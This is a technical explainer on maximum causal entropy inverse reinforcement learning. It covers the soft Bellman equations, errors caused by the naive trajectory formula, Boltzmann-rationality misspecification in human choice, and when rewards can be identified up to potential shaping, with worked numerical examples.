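Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, impose that requirement. They take the transition probabilities as given and maximise only the randomness of the actions, each conditioned on what the agent knew when it acted. This quantity is the *causal entropy*. With discounting, and in an MDP, where the current state is all the agent needs to know, it is

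H(A‖S) = the average of −Σ γᵗ log π(a_t|s_t)

Ordinary entropy would also count the environment's randomness. For undiscounted trajectories from a fixed start, Gleave and Toyer split the total entropy into the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions. Suppose two doors have the same reward, but one leads to a single room and the other to one of four rooms at random. Ordinary trajectory entropy is highest when the agent picks the second door 80 percent of the time, because that makes all five rooms equally likely. Causal entropy is highest when the agent picks each door half the time. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* describes the difference as "bonus entropy" that draws a policy towards unpredictable parts of the environment. The naive formula avoids this bias because its four weights of 1/4 add up to one, but it is wrong when the random outcomes differ in value.

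Another option, *conditional entropy*, measures how uncertain the actions are to someone who has seen the whole sequence of states, including later ones. An agent that gambles half the time has a causal entropy of log 2, but its conditional entropy is zero because the final state reveals whether it gambled. Conditional entropy can never exceed causal entropy, because extra information can't increase entropy.

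Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also extend maximum entropy's worst-case guarantee to this setting. If a forecaster knows the transition probabilities and the expert's average features, and must predict each action from past states and actions alone, the policy with the highest causal entropy gives the smallest worst-case log loss. They note that maximising joint or conditional entropy and then averaging over future states does not provide this guarantee.

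### The soft Bellman equations

As before, the observer requires the policy's average features to match the expert's, and the multipliers on these constraints become reward weights. For given weights, the policy must maximise the average of

Σ γᵗ [r(s_t,a_t) − log π(a_t|s_t)]

which is total reward plus causal entropy. One can solve this backwards from the end. Let V(s), the *soft value*, be the highest average of future reward plus entropy obtainable from state s. Taking action a is then worth

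Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')]

where E averages over next states with their real probabilities. In state s, the agent needs action probabilities that maximise Σ π(a|s)[Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)]. With a multiplier η to make them add up to one, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) − 1 − η = 0

So π(a|s) is proportional to exp Q(s,a). Dividing by the sum of these exponentials, and putting the result back into the objective, gives

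V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

These are the *soft Bellman equations*. They replace the maximum of Q(s,a) in the ordinary Bellman equations for optimal planning with the log of a sum of exponentials. The soft value exceeds that maximum by at most the log of the number of actions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with γ below 1 the equations have a unique solution, and that applying them repeatedly from any starting guess multiplies the error by at most γ each round. At γ = 0.9, a hundred rounds reduce the error more than 37,000-fold.

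In the gamble, the safe action has Q = 1 and the risky one has Q = 0.5 · 2 + 0.5 · (−100) = −49. The causal model therefore picks the risky action with probability e⁻⁴⁹/(e¹ + e⁻⁴⁹) ≈ 2 × 10⁻²². The naive formula averages the exponentiated rewards over the outcomes, while the causal model averages the rewards first and then exponentiates. The causal model's probability of picking the risky action depends on the temperature, and rises to 0.7 percent at α = 10.

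Inference can give the same answer if it doesn't change the probabilities of chance events. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) looks for the closest approximation to the naive distribution, but keeps the true start and transition probabilities and varies only the policy. The transition terms then cancel from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and minimising what remains is the same as maximising reward plus causal entropy. The causal model is therefore the closest distribution to the naive one that an agent could actually produce.

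### How the naive formula distorts a recovered reward

The error matters for inverse reinforcement learning because an observer who expects too much luck misreads the expert's choices. Suppose losing the gamble costs 2 instead of 100, so that the risky action pays 0 on average. An expert with a reward of 1 per unit of payoff, acting as the causal model describes, gambles 26.9 percent of the time and earns 0.731 on average. The observer knows the payoffs and fits a single weight to match that average:

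| | Safe | Win | Lose | Weight on payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, and causal fit | 73.1% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 1 |
| Naive fit | 52.2% | 29.2% | 18.7% | 0.11 |

The causal fit recovers the true weight. The naive fit attributes part of the expert's income to winning more often than losing, so a very weak preference for payoff is enough to explain the rest. It predicts that the expert gambles 48 percent of the time.

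The algorithm that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008 has a different problem on this example. It takes action probabilities from the naive formula but combines them with the real transition probabilities to compute the average features. No weight then matches the expert, because the probability of the safe action never rises above 53 percent. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (2009) moves the average over next states inside the exponent, as the causal model does. But its printed formula averages Z(s'), whereas the 2010 derivation averages log Z(s'), the soft value.

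The causal version keeps the original method's gradient, which is the expert's average features minus the model's. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey treat the underlying problem as convex, while Gleave and Toyer say that it generally isn't. They differ because they use different variables. Average features are linear in the probabilities of whole action sequences, where each action is conditioned on the states so far, but they involve products of the action probabilities at each step.

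Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested the method on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances. They generated five demonstrations of 100 time steps each by adding noise to the actions of a controller designed for hovering. They learned cost functions with their method and with maximum margin planning, and scored the resulting controllers on the original cost. Maximum margin planning did poorly because no cost function makes such imperfect flying optimal. The controller optimal for the causal-entropy cost did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better. This result supports the method's handling of imperfect experts, but it is weaker evidence about its handling of luck because the comparison did not include the naive formula.

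### The reward in a single action

Taking the logarithm of the policy in the soft Bellman equations gives an identity for each step:

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s)

At temperature α, the left side becomes α log π(a|s). The transition probabilities now enter only through the average over next states, so a lucky result does not change what the observer infers from the action. In the milder gamble, the log probability of the risky action is 1 lower than that of the safe one, which equals the difference in their average payoffs. The observer can learn nothing else about the two outcomes from the expert's choices, because a gamble that paid 10 or −10 would produce the same behaviour.

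An action's log probability, however, depends on future value as well as immediate reward. A driver may often take a slow slip road because it leads to a fast motorway, and the high log probability then comes from V(s'). To isolate r(s,a), the observer has to know V, which the demonstrations do not determine.

Adding up the identity along an undiscounted trajectory that ends with a value of zero gives

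Σ log π(a_t|s_t) = R(τ) − V(s₀) − Σ [V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s_{t+1})]]

Each bracketed term measures luck, meaning how much better the next state was than the agent could expect when it acted. In the milder gamble, V(s₀) is 1.313. A win has a total reward of 2 and luck of +2, while a loss has −2 for both. In either case, subtracting luck and V(s₀) from the total reward gives −1.313, the log of 0.269. So even without its transition terms, the log density equals total reward minus luck, up to a constant for the starting state.

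In a deterministic environment there are no surprises, so for a fixed start state the equation becomes log p(τ) = R(τ) − V(s₀). This is the identity for whole trajectories, with V(s₀) = log Z.

Discounting breaks that identity even in a deterministic environment. Suppose an agent can stop at once for a reward of 0, or continue to a second choice between rewards of 2 and 0. Stopping at once and continuing to the 0 have the same total reward, so without discounting each has a probability of 11 percent. With γ = 0.5, the agent stops at once 26 percent of the time and continues to the 0 9 percent of the time. Gleave and Toyer restore the identity by weighting each log probability by γᵗ, so that Σ γᵗ log π(a_t|s_t) = R(τ) − V(s₀), but the left side is then no longer the log of a probability distribution over trajectories. Levine interprets discounting as a chance of 1 − γ that the run ends after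 each action. Under that interpretation the environment is random, which would explain why the identity fails.

Reward is therefore tied to the log probability of actions, through the value of the states they lead to. It is tied to the log density of whole trajectories only when the environment is deterministic and there is no discounting. Comparing the expert with a baseline in the same environment cancels the transition probabilities, but not the differences between V at the states reached and its expected value. According to *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024), most existing methods still focus on deterministic settings, and in random ones they perform much worse, take excessive risks and need more data.

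## Whether people choose in proportion to exponentiated reward

The preceding derivations assume that the expert picks actions with probability proportional to exp Q(s,a) or, on a road map, routes with probability proportional to exp R(τ). Researchers call this *Boltzmann rationality* or *noisy rationality* when they use it to describe people. If people don't choose this way, an observer can still take the log of someone's choice probabilities, but the result may not be that person's reward.

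### Mistakes or changing tastes

The assumption has the advantage of tolerating mistakes. Suppose a driver takes the river road on 99 mornings and the hill road on one. If the driver always chose optimally, this record would have zero probability unless the two routes had equal reward, so a single odd morning would force the observer to conclude that the driver is indifferent. Under the exponential formula, the observer instead infers that the river road's reward is higher by log 99 ≈ 4.6. The formula also assumes as little as possible beyond the known averages, but that is not evidence that the driver chooses this way.

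Economists reach the same formula by another route and call it the *logit model*. Suppose that every morning the driver adds a private shock to each route's reward, such as a passing wish to see the water, and takes the route with the highest sum. The observer sees the choice but not the shocks. Let the shocks be independent and follow a *Gumbel distribution*, in which a shock falls below x with probability exp(−e⁻ˣ). Route k wins with a sum of x if its shock equals x − R_k and every other route i has a shock below x − R_i. Multiplying these probabilities and integrating over x gives

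P(k) = exp(R_k) ∫ e⁻ˣ exp(−S e⁻ˣ) dx = exp(R_k)/S, where S = Σ exp(R_i)

John Rust used such shocks in a 1987 model of engine replacement, where each decision affects later ones. Kang proves that when the shocks average zero, such models yield exactly the soft Bellman equations. Nobody can therefore tell from a record of states and actions whether a person has shifting tastes or randomises for the sake of entropy.

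The difference still matters to anyone who wants to help the driver. The driver with rewards of −32, −33 and −34 uses the river road 67 percent of the time. If the other trips are mistakes, the driver's average reward is −32.42, and a navigation system that always chose the river road would raise it to −32. If those trips reflect passing tastes, the average including the shocks is log S = −31.59, and the same system would lower it to −32 by overriding the driver on a third of mornings.

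### Fitting behaviour without finding preferences

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) separates two uses of IRL. An engineer who wants a machine to imitate an expert can treat the exponential formula as a convenience, because any reward that produces the right behaviour will do. Someone who wants to know what a person prefers needs the formula to be true, or at least wrong only in ways that don't distort the inferred preferences.

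An unrestricted reward lets the exponentiated-reward formula fit almost any behaviour, so a good fit does not show that people choose this way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the reward that fits need not be the agent's own. Comparing the formula with an alternative is more informative.

*Who is More Bayesian* (2025) supports the idea that people err less when the right answer is clearer. It reanalyses experiments in which people judged which of two cages a sample of balls came from. A logit model fitted their choices significantly better than a model with the same number of parameters in which people guess at random 38 percent of the time and otherwise follow Bayes' rule. Under the guessing model, 19 percent of answers are wrong however clear the evidence, and it fitted worst on the easy cases. Paying participants made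 almost no difference to their behaviour.

The formula also doesn't specify which quantity belongs in the exponent. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studied people who compared short stretches of behaviour, and tested several quantities that might explain their preferences. A model based on one of these, the change in expected future reward over the stretch, predicted answers better when the question was designed to elicit that quantity than when people answered a control question. How the experimenter asks the question can therefore affect what an observer infers from the comparisons.

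### Habit, ignorance and closed roads

Choice frequencies depend on more than reward. Consider again the driver for whom the high street is worth 1 less than the river road, and an observer who applies the exponential formula in each of these situations:

| Situation | River / high / hill | Inferred reward of the high street relative to the river road |
|---|---|---|
| The formula holds | 67% / 24% / 9% | −1.00 |
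| Out of habit, the driver takes the high street four mornings in five | 13% / 85% / 2% | +1.85 |
| The driver wrongly believes the river road takes 26 minutes | 0.5% / 73% / 27% | +5.00 |
| The river road is closed every other morning | 33% / 49% / 18% | +0.38 |

In the last three cases the inferred preference has the wrong sign, and observing more mornings only makes the observer surer of it. The observer can correct these cases, respectively, by including yesterday's route in the state, modeling the driver's beliefs, or recording which roads were open, but each remedy needs information or assumptions beyond the observed choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that a wrong list of available options, the problem in the last case, can be catastrophic for the inferred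 reward.

People may learn more about the reward as they gain experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that Boltzmann rationality models imperfect optimisation, not learning or exploration. It therefore also assumes that the person's estimates of reward converge to the truth, with a total error that grows more slowly than the number of decisions. The average error then shrinks towards zero, and later choices become more informative than early ones.

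Inattention can persist even in experienced people. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats a person's comparisons as attention-filtered measurements of the reward they would endorse after considering everything relevant. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice. The driver earns 100 for reaching the goal and loses 100 for hitting a parked car, and on ice the car slips sideways with probability 0.4. They generated 100 trips and fitted an IRL model with adjustable decision noise, discounting and bonuses for driving on ice. The simulated driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted policy crossed the first, largely avoided the second and sometimes never reached the goal.

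Banerjee and colleagues chose this scenario to show that such failures are possible. Their reward had few free parameters, and a more flexible one might have fitted the trips better, but only by modeling the driver as preferring ice.

### Preferences and irrationality

A fixed temperature treats every departure from the best choice as uniform noise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that this cannot account for systematic bias. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much ignoring bias harms reward inference. They simulated people who each had one bias, such as optimism, short-sightedness or an illusion of control. They used simulations because nobody can check an inferred reward against a real person's true one, and the person's own report of it may be biased too. An observer who treated the simulated people as noisily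 rational sometimes ended up with worse beliefs about the reward than one who ignored their behaviour and kept the initial guess.

However, a bias that the observer models correctly can make behaviour more informative. In one example, a far-sighted driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they like speed, so the manoeuvre doesn't reveal their preference. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, while one who doesn't like speed stays put. In small random environments, every bias tested except one based on prospect theory had some setting that revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did. An observer who knew the type of bias but not its exact strength also inferred the reward better than one who assumed noisy rationality.

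This raises the question of whether an observer could learn the biases and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot separate them. They describe a person as a reward plus a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. A driver who always takes the river road could be

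- a competent planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the driver actually does and 0 for everything else;
- a planner that produces this policy regardless of the reward, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that seeks the lowest reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the driver does.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not reveal what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. No pair can be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy. Each of the three explanations above adds only a few instructions to a program for the policy, so all three are close to the minimum. A realistic account of someone's wishes and biases contains more information than their policy does, so it is longer. Reversing the signs in such an account, so that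 the person competently pursues the opposite of what they want, adds almost nothing to its length.

MaxEnt IRL avoids the problem by fixing the planner in advance. Its formula, exp(R/α), gives the same probabilities if both R and α change sign, and only the assumption that α is positive rules out a driver who seeks low reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" because no observation of behaviour can establish them. They add that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that people share these assumptions. Their argument about simplicity is only partly formal, since program length depends on the programming language. A contrived language could make the realistic account the shortest, though an observer would need a reason to choose that language.

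### Counting two lanes as two routes

The exponential formula also depends on what counts as a separate option. Suppose two roads to work are equally good, and one of them has two lanes. If the driver follows the formula and treats each lane as an option, he takes the two-lane road 2/3 of the time. An observer who counts only two roads then wrongly infers that the two-lane road is better by log 2 ≈ 0.69. If the driver instead splits his mornings evenly between the roads and uses both lanes equally, an observer who counts three options wrongly infers that each lane is worse than the other road by log 2.

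Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace this problem to the formula's origin in theories of choice among distinct options. Paths for a car or a robot arm vary continuously, so every path has many near-duplicates, and some have more than others. Their correction divides each trajectory's weight by its total similarity to all the trajectories available:

p(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)) / Σ s(τ,τ'), with the sum over all trajectories τ'

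The similarity s is largest when two trajectories have the same features, and it falls off as a bell curve with the distance between them. If the two lanes are identical and unlike the other road, each lane has a total similarity of 2 and the other road has 1. The probabilities are then 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, as if there were two options. If the lanes are only half similar to each other, the two-lane road gets 57 percent of the probability. The correction acts as a baseline distribution that gives less weight to crowded regions, so the recovered reward is the log probability plus the log of the total similarity.

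Bobu and colleagues tested this with 80 online participants, three of whom failed an attention check. One group saw two equally short routes around an obstacle, one on each side, plus a clearly worse route, and 47.5 percent chose the left route. Another group saw the same picture with two more routes on the right. From the first group's choices, the exponential formula predicts that the left share falls to 23 percent, while the corrected formula keeps it at 47.5 percent. The observed share was 41 percent (15 of 37 people), which differs significantly from the first prediction but not from the second. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 56 percent, so the study cannot show how complete the correction should be.

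In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, inference worked best when the observer assumed the model that had generated the choices. Bobu and colleagues also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and checked whether the inferred reward stayed the same when they sampled different sets of alternative movements. When they used one demonstration at a time, the corrected model was more consistent in two of the three tasks, at least with small samples. When they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the uncorrected model was more consistent. They could not tell which model was more accurate because nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

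### Which departures are harmless

Skalse and Abate's 2022 theorems describe which false assumptions about behaviour are harmless when an observer infers reward from unlimited data. An error is harmless in the strict sense if the inferred reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, and in a weaker sense if the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

| Observer's assumption | Departures that preserve the optimal policies | Departures that preserve the ranking |
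|---|---|---|
| People act optimally | None | None (the ranking is unknown even if the assumption is true) |
| Probability is exponential in the value of an action followed by optimal behaviour | Any in which the best actions remain the most probable and every action is possible | A wrong temperature |
| MaxEnt, with soft values | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong temperature |

The last two assumptions are easy to confuse because many papers call both Boltzmann rationality. Suppose one turn leads to a single road worth 1, and another leads to a choice of three roads worth 0.5 each. Under the assumption based on optimal values, the driver takes the better turn 62 percent of the time. Under MaxEnt, the three roads have a soft value of 0.5 + log 3 ≈ 1.60, and the driver takes the worse turn 65 percent of the time. The most probable action under MaxEnt need not be the best one,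 so MaxEnt lacks the broad guarantee in the second row.

Assuming the wrong temperature is harmless if the expert's temperature is the same everywhere, because the error only rescales the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same fact to handle experts who are more or less random than the observer assumes. The condition fails for someone who chooses carefully on motorways and carelessly on side streets.

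The observer also has to know the discount factor and the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024) show that an error in either, however small, can make the inferred reward very different from the true one. With discount factor γ, adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a reward leaves behaviour unchanged for any function Φ. If the true discount factor is γ', this addition leaves an unwanted term of (γ − γ')Φ(s'). Φ can be arbitrarily large, so this term can outweigh the true reward even when γ and γ' are almost equal.

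Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous behavioural model guarantees a nearly correct reward when the observed policy is slightly off. A driver who picks the river road 50.5 percent of the time slightly prefers it, while one who picks it 49.5 percent of the time slightly prefers the alternative. Confusing the two counts as a complete reversal because the measure of error ignores the size of rewards. These are worst-case results over broad sets of rewards, and they note that restricting the rewards might avoid some of them.

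Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct cases where a tiny error in the model of the person makes the inferred reward badly wrong, but they consider such cases unlikely in practice. They show that, under certain conditions, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most 2D/c. Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one, averaged over the states the person visits, and c measures how sharply the log probabilities curve as the parameters change. An assumed policy closer to the real one, as measured by D, therefore gives a smaller bound on the error.

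The result requires *log-concavity*, which rules out cases where raising a reward first makes people choose an action less often and then more often. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases meet this condition, but a simple navigation problem violates it. In their experiments with grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, including one with human demonstrations, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward. Skalse and Abate object that the bound assumes a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack.

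### Limited foresight in pedestrians and drivers

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, tested the assumption that people plan over the whole future. They used recordings of 52 people crossing simulated roads and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Their standard model was adversarial IRL, a neural-network method built on the MaxEnt assumption. Their alternative learns one reward but several policies, each of which adds up rewards over a limited number of steps and estimates the rest. It then mixes these policies according to the situation. They tested all models on road layouts and traffic scenarios kept out of training:

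| Model | Pedestrian actions predicted | Average log probability | Highway actions predicted | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.9% | −15.67 | 62.9% | −4.42 |
| One limited planning depth | 61.0% | −2.11 | 65.4% | −2.68 |
| Mix of depths, fixed within an episode | 61.7% | −1.66 | 67.5% | −1.74 |
| Mix of depths, varying by situation | 64.7% | −1.58 | 71.8% | −1.51 |
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9% | −0.95 | 79.4% | −0.62 |

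Limiting foresight improved the predictions in both tasks, and letting it vary by situation improved them further. But in log probability, even the best reward-based model barely beats guessing evenly among the five available actions, which would score −1.61, and the standard model does far worse. The training algorithm may be partly responsible, since behaviour cloning does much better on the same data.

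The rewards changed less than the predictions did. Kim and colleagues compared each participant's rewards under the standard model and the situation-dependent one, and the average correlations were about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Rewards from repeated training runs of the situation-dependent model correlated at about 0.80 and 0.87, so changing the assumption about foresight altered the reward only slightly more than retraining did. Both models could still share an error, because the study has no independent measure of what participants wanted.

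The pedestrian rewards also differed from the participants' immediate choices. Kim and colleagues divided the crossing task into ten situations by position on the road and distance to the nearest car. Both models' rewards favoured stepping forward over standing still in all ten, but participants stood still more often in six.

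## Different rewards behind the same behaviour

Even if an expert chooses exactly as the MaxEnt model assumes, an observer who knows the probability of every action still doesn't know the soft value. Many rewards therefore fit the expert's behaviour, and a single formula describes all of them.

### The identification theorem

Let π be a policy that gives every action a positive probability, let γ be below 1, and let v be any function of the state. Then the reward

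r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

makes π the optimal policy for reward plus causal entropy, and v is its soft value. No reward outside this family makes π optimal.

To prove that these rewards work, guess that the soft value V equals v. The value of an action is then

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[v(s')] = log π(a|s) + v(s)

because the two averages over next states cancel. Exponentiating and summing over actions gives exp v(s) times the sum of the probabilities, which is 1. The log of the sum is therefore v(s), as the soft Bellman equations require. Those equations have only one solution, so the guess is right, and the policy exp(Q − V) is π.

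No other rewards make π optimal. If r makes π optimal and V is its soft value function, the soft Bellman equations give log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s). Solving for r gives the formula above with v = V.

Kang credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who worked on economists' models of repeated choice with random shocks. Cao and colleagues proved it for experts who maximise reward plus entropy. They also explain it by counting free parameters. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk entries, but a policy has only n(k−1) free probabilities because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one value v(s) for each state.

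Any two rewards in the family differ by potential shaping, that is, by γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) had shown that adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a reward never changes the optimal policy. Over a trajectory, the additions sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

since each later term cancels part of the one before. The agent cannot change its starting state, so the addition does not affect its choices. The theorem adds that for a MaxEnt expert, shaping is the *only* change with no effect on the policy. An expert who always takes the best action leaves more open. For example, lowering the reward of an action that such an expert never takes changes nothing.

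### A two-state example

An expert moves between two states, A and B, with γ = 0.9. The action "stay" keeps it where it is, and "switch" takes it to the other state. In either state, it picks the action that leads to B 80 percent of the time. These three rewards all produce that policy:

| State and action | Probability | v = 0 everywhere | v(A) = 0, v(B) = 10 | v(A) = 0, v(B) = 1.54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
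| A, stay | 20% | −1.61 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| A, switch | 80% | −0.22 | −9.22 | −1.61 |
| B, stay | 80% | −0.22 | 0.78 | −0.07 |
| B, switch | 20% | −1.61 | 8.39 | −0.07 |

With v = 0, the reward is log π. With v(B) = 10, the reward is −9.22 for moving from A to B and +8.39 for leaving B. The agent still moves from A to B 80 percent of the time because it expects to make up the loss later, even though its reward looks like that of an agent that dislikes B.

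In the last column, the reward depends only on the state, and B's reward is 1.54 higher than A's. This is the only state-only reward that fits, up to a constant added to both entries. A state-only reward gives both actions in state A the same immediate reward, so the gap in their log probabilities, log 4 ≈ 1.39, must come entirely from the next states. Hence 0.9[v(B) − v(A)] = 1.39, so v(B) − v(A) = 1.54, and the formula then gives the same difference between the two rewards.

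Now swap the effects of the actions, so that "stay" moves the agent to the other state and "switch" keeps it where it is. Alternatively, leave the actions alone and make the agent less patient, with γ = 0.5. Retraining an agent on each reward gives these shares of time in B:

| Reward | Original | Actions swapped | Original actions, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log π (v = 0) | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| v(B) = 10 | 80% | almost 100% | 7% |
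| State-only | 80% | 80% | 68% |

The agent trained on log π now spends 80 percent of its time in A. Its soft value is zero everywhere, so it never plans ahead and keeps choosing the same actions even when their effects change. Log π is a valid reward for the original policy, but it transfers no better than behaviour cloning.

The other rewards change their predictions because the term γE[v(s')] averages over next states in the *old* environment. Potential shaping in the new environment can remove everything from the reward except

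log π(a|s) + γ(E_new[v(s')] − E_old[v(s')])

The function v had no effect on the original policy, but it now matters wherever the average next value has changed. With v(B) = 10, it adds 9 for an action that now leads to B instead of A and subtracts 9 for the reverse change. Shaping would remain harmless if the agent recomputed it from the new next states, but a table of rewards for states and actions still includes shaping computed from the old ones.

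### Temperature and behaviour the expert never shows

The unknown temperature α still leaves the scale of the reward open. With α included, the formula is

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')]

Multiplying both the reward and the temperature by ten leaves the expert's policy unchanged in every environment, so observing more environments does not determine the reward's scale.

The theorem also assumes that the observer knows the policy in every state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop this assumption for tasks with a fixed number of steps, including tasks with continuous states and actions. They prove that two rewards produce the same distribution of trajectories exactly when the rewards differ by potential shaping plus changes on *null sets*, sets of states and actions that the expert has zero probability of visiting. If the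 two-state world had a third state C that no action reached, C could have any reward, and the observer could not tell from the demonstrations whether the expert would use a new road to C.

A MaxEnt expert gives every available action a positive probability, so its null sets depend on the starting states and transitions but not on the reward. With limited data, however, an observer can also miss rare actions. An action worth 10 less than the best one has a probability of at most e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. After a hundred demonstrations, the observer has probably never seen it and cannot tell whether it is worth 10 less or 20 less.

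For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the undetermined directions in the weights don't depend on the true weights. An observer who knows the environment can therefore find these directions before collecting any data. On the three original commuting routes, one such direction is 2 per minute and 5 per turn, which gives every route the same total.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

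To narrow the family further, the observer has to assume something about the reward or see the expert in more situations. Economists often assume that the reward of one action in each state is known. Machine-learning researchers more often assume that the reward depends only on the state.

A state-only reward must satisfy the formula for every action at once. For any two actions a and a' in the same state, this requires

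log π(a|s) − log π(a'|s) = γ(E[v(s')|s,a] − E[v(s')|s,a'])

These equations may have no solution, so the assumption that reward depends only on the state is partly testable. Suppose the expert moves from A to B 80 percent of the time but stays in B only 60 percent of the time. The choices in A then require v(B) − v(A) = 1.54, but the choices in B require 0.45, so no state-only reward fits. In such cases, Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares solution that keeps the reward's dependence on actions small.

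An expert can pass the test even when the assumption is false. For example, an expert that likes the actions themselves, "switch" in A and "stay" in B, with log π as its true reward, also heads for B 80 percent of the time. The observer would find a state-only reward that fits this behaviour perfectly and predict that the expert would spend 80 percent of its time in B after the swap, but it would spend only 20 percent there.

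If a state-only reward fits, it is unique up to a constant when the equations determine v up to a constant, that is, when constant functions are the only ones whose average over next states is the same for every action in each state. For deterministic environments, Cao and colleagues express this condition with a graph that links two states whenever some state, possibly one of the two, has an action leading to each. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if these links connect all the states, directly or through others. In the two-state example, A has one action leading to A and another leading to B, so A and B are linked.

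The condition fails for a delivery driver who must return to the depot after every visit. From the depot, the driver can go to customer X or customer Y. This links X and Y, but no state offers a choice between the depot and a customer. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the depot's reward and subtracting 1/0.9 (about 1.11) from each customer's leaves the driver's behaviour unchanged, because the discounted loss at the next customer cancels the gain at the depot. The observer can learn whether the driver prefers X to Y, but not whether the driver would stay at X if given the option.

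A state that no action leads to has no links either. If the driver starts from home and never returns there, home can have any reward.

In random environments, different rewards can produce the same policy even when the graph is connected. Suppose that in every state the expert chooses between going to X for certain and tossing a coin between Y and Z. The graph links X to both Y and Z, so it is connected. But raising Y's reward by 1 and lowering Z's by 1 doesn't change the average value of the coin toss, so the policy stays the same. Cao and colleagues show that a connected graph is enough if each state has as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as it has possible next states. The example doesn't meet this condition because each state has two actions and three possible next states. A well-known adversarial method for learning state-only rewards relies on a version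 of the graph condition, but according to Cao and colleagues its original statement leaves the role of actions unclear.

### Several environments, discount factors or experts

Another approach allows the reward to depend on actions but observes behaviour in two environments. If the same reward produced policy π₁ in one and π₂ in the other, then for every state and action

log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s')] = log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s')]

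With n states and k actions, these are nk equations in 2n unknown values. Adding a constant to the reward changes both sets of values without changing either policy, so at least one degree of freedom always remains. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is determined up to a constant if there are no other degrees of freedom.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple test for this. For each action, they place the matrices I − γ₁P₁ and I − γ₂P₂ side by side, where P₁ and P₂ hold that action's transition probabilities, and then stack the results for all actions. For n states, the reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that it contains 2n − 1 independent equations. The two-state example reaches the required rank of 3 with either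 the original and swapped actions or discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5.

The second environment helps distinguish the two rewards. If d is v(B) − v(A) in the original environment, the log odds of heading for B after the swap are −1.39 + 1.8d. An expert that still heads for B 80 percent of the time has log odds of 1.39, so d = 1.54 and the reward is the state-only one. An expert that now heads for B only 20 percent of the time has log odds of −1.39, so d = 0 and the reward is log π.

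Rolland and colleagues generated random transition probabilities for worlds with 18 states and 5 actions, and all 100 trials passed the rank test. A 100-square grid world passed with two levels of movement noise, and also with one noise level and two discount factors. When only the discount factor differs, the requirement is the same as for determining a state-only reward from a single expert. The delivery driver example therefore fails here too, however many discount factors the observer sees.

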